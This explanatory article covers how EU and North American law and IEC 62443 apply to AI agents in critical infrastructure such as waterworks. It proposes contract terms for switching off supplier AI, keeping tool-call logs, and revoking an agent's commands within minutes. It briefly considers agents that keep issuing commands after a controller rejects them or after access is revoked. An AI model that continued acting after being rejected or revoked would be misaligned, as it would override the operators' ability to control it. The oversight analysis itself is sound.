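A ban on live face recognition by police in public places already applies, with narrow exceptions. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police using cameras to look for wanted people in a shopping mall. The ban doesn't cover a warehouse operator searching its own recordings.

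Footage of recognisable people is personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The law limits processing to what its purpose requires, which is a good legal reason to give an agent 12 hours of footage from one camera instead of a month from all 60. It also requires suitable security, extra justification for using faces to identify people, and a contract with any company that processes the images on the camera owner's behalf. Home cameras are usually exempt, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a home camera filming a public street.

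The **NIS2** directive requires organisations in 18 critical sectors to manage cybersecurity risks, as O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*. A private compliance site, *The NIS 2 Directive*, lists access control, asset management and supply-chain security among the required measures. The directive has no special rules for agents, but these measures cover an agent's account like any other. Operators must also give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

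NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. In July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice for failing to finish theirs, according to Kitson's *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (2026). The scope may also change, because the Commission proposed a new category in January for companies just above medium size, according to heise's *Cybersecurity*.

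The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, so it binds the maker of a camera recorder rather than the warehouse that uses it. From December 2027, products must come with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. A recorder that lets any device on the Wi-Fi use its cameras without a login would be hard to defend under that rule. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, which probably includes many community-built MCP servers.

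**NERC CIP.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory standards cover the main power grid, but not waterworks, offices or most local power lines. Operators must block network traffic that has no approved reason to enter a protected system, whether a person or an agent sends it. They must also be able to cut off a vendor's remote access. Operators have 24 hours to remove a dismissed person's remote access, but this rule is about people, and it isn't clear that retiring an agent would trigger it.

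### Who does what under IEC 62443

Laws like NIS2 don't specify who should set a limit or close an account. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, divides responsibility more specifically among the owner, the integrator and the product supplier. The owner decides how much risk is acceptable, runs the security programme and controls who has access. The integrator designs and configures the system, including the boundaries between parts of the network. The product supplier develops equipment securely, builds in functions such as logins and logs, and fixes vulnerabilities. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but Passwork's *NIS2 compliance latest news* (2026) describes a non-binding European document that links the standards' requirements to NIS2 duties.

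The series has no separate role for an AI supplier. A company that sells a packaged agent is a product supplier, and one that operates the agent remotely is also a service provider. A company that only supplies the model to another vendor may have no contract with the plant. CISA tells owners to agree on responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator.

The waterworks chooses a dosing limit of 50 to 150 ppm, the integrator loads it into the controller, and the controller's maker ensures that the controller enforces it. The AI supplier should ensure that its agent stops after the controller repeatedly rejects its commands. Each task needs a named person responsible for it. Otherwise, the integrator may assume that the AI supplier has limited the dose, while the supplier assumes that the integrator has.

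Under the EU AI Act, these roles can shift. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general assistant as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes such uses. But an owner who gives an ordinary assistant a high-risk job can take on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then share documents, known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An owner should therefore check for that exclusion before connecting a general assistant to a safety function, because it may take on the provider's duties with no right to this help.

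### Contract terms to seek

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Embedded AI | A list of every AI feature, the model behind it and where it runs, with notice before the supplier adds another |
| Switching it off | The owner can disable each AI feature, and the equipment keeps its ordinary functions |
| Data use | No training on plant data or footage without written consent, with agreed storage places and deletion dates |
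| Logs | Every tool call in a readable format, available for a year, even if the contract ends |
| Incident notice | Notice within 24 hours of a break-in or a finding that the AI can act unsafely |
| Revocation time | No command from the supplier's agent more than five minutes after notice, including queued ones |

CISA recommends the first three terms and a bill of materials, which lists a product's software components. The revocation clause should let the owner test revocation, because the owner can't rely on a promise of five minutes that nobody has measured. The owner also needs its own way to block access at the gateway in case the supplier doesn't respond.

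According to the Commission's draft, a critical entity that wants to keep its status secret can require a product to meet the high-risk rules without explaining why. The amended Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, but exempts suppliers of free open-source tools. The owner's contract should therefore make the integrator responsible for any community-built connector it uses.

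A small waterworks can't rewrite a large vendor's standard terms, but it can refuse products whose AI it can't switch off, or join other utilities in asking for the same clauses.

### The case for binding rules and the case for guidance

Supporters of binding rules can point out that the people at risk rarely get a say. Residents can't inspect the waterworks' gateway, and patients filmed in a hospital didn't sign its camera contract. Voluntary advice is also easy to ignore when following it costs money. Two security firms had warned Verkada before the 2021 breach, and intruders found default passwords on Polish energy equipment two years after the attack at Aliquippa showed the danger.

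The main argument for guidance is that it can be issued faster. Six agencies from five countries published advice on AI agents 19 months before the AI Act's infrastructure rules are due to apply. The European Union says it postponed those rules partly because technical standards were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A detailed rule can also be out of date by the time it takes effect, and a small utility may spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on a flow switch.

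Much of this disagreement depends on what a rule specifies. A law that required operators to prove how quickly they can stop an agent would stay relevant as technology changed, unlike one that required a particular login protocol. NERC's 24-hour limit works this way, but an agent sending one command a minute could send 1,440 in that time. A better rule would make each operator set a deadline based on how quickly its process can cause harm, then pass a timed test showing it can meet that deadline.
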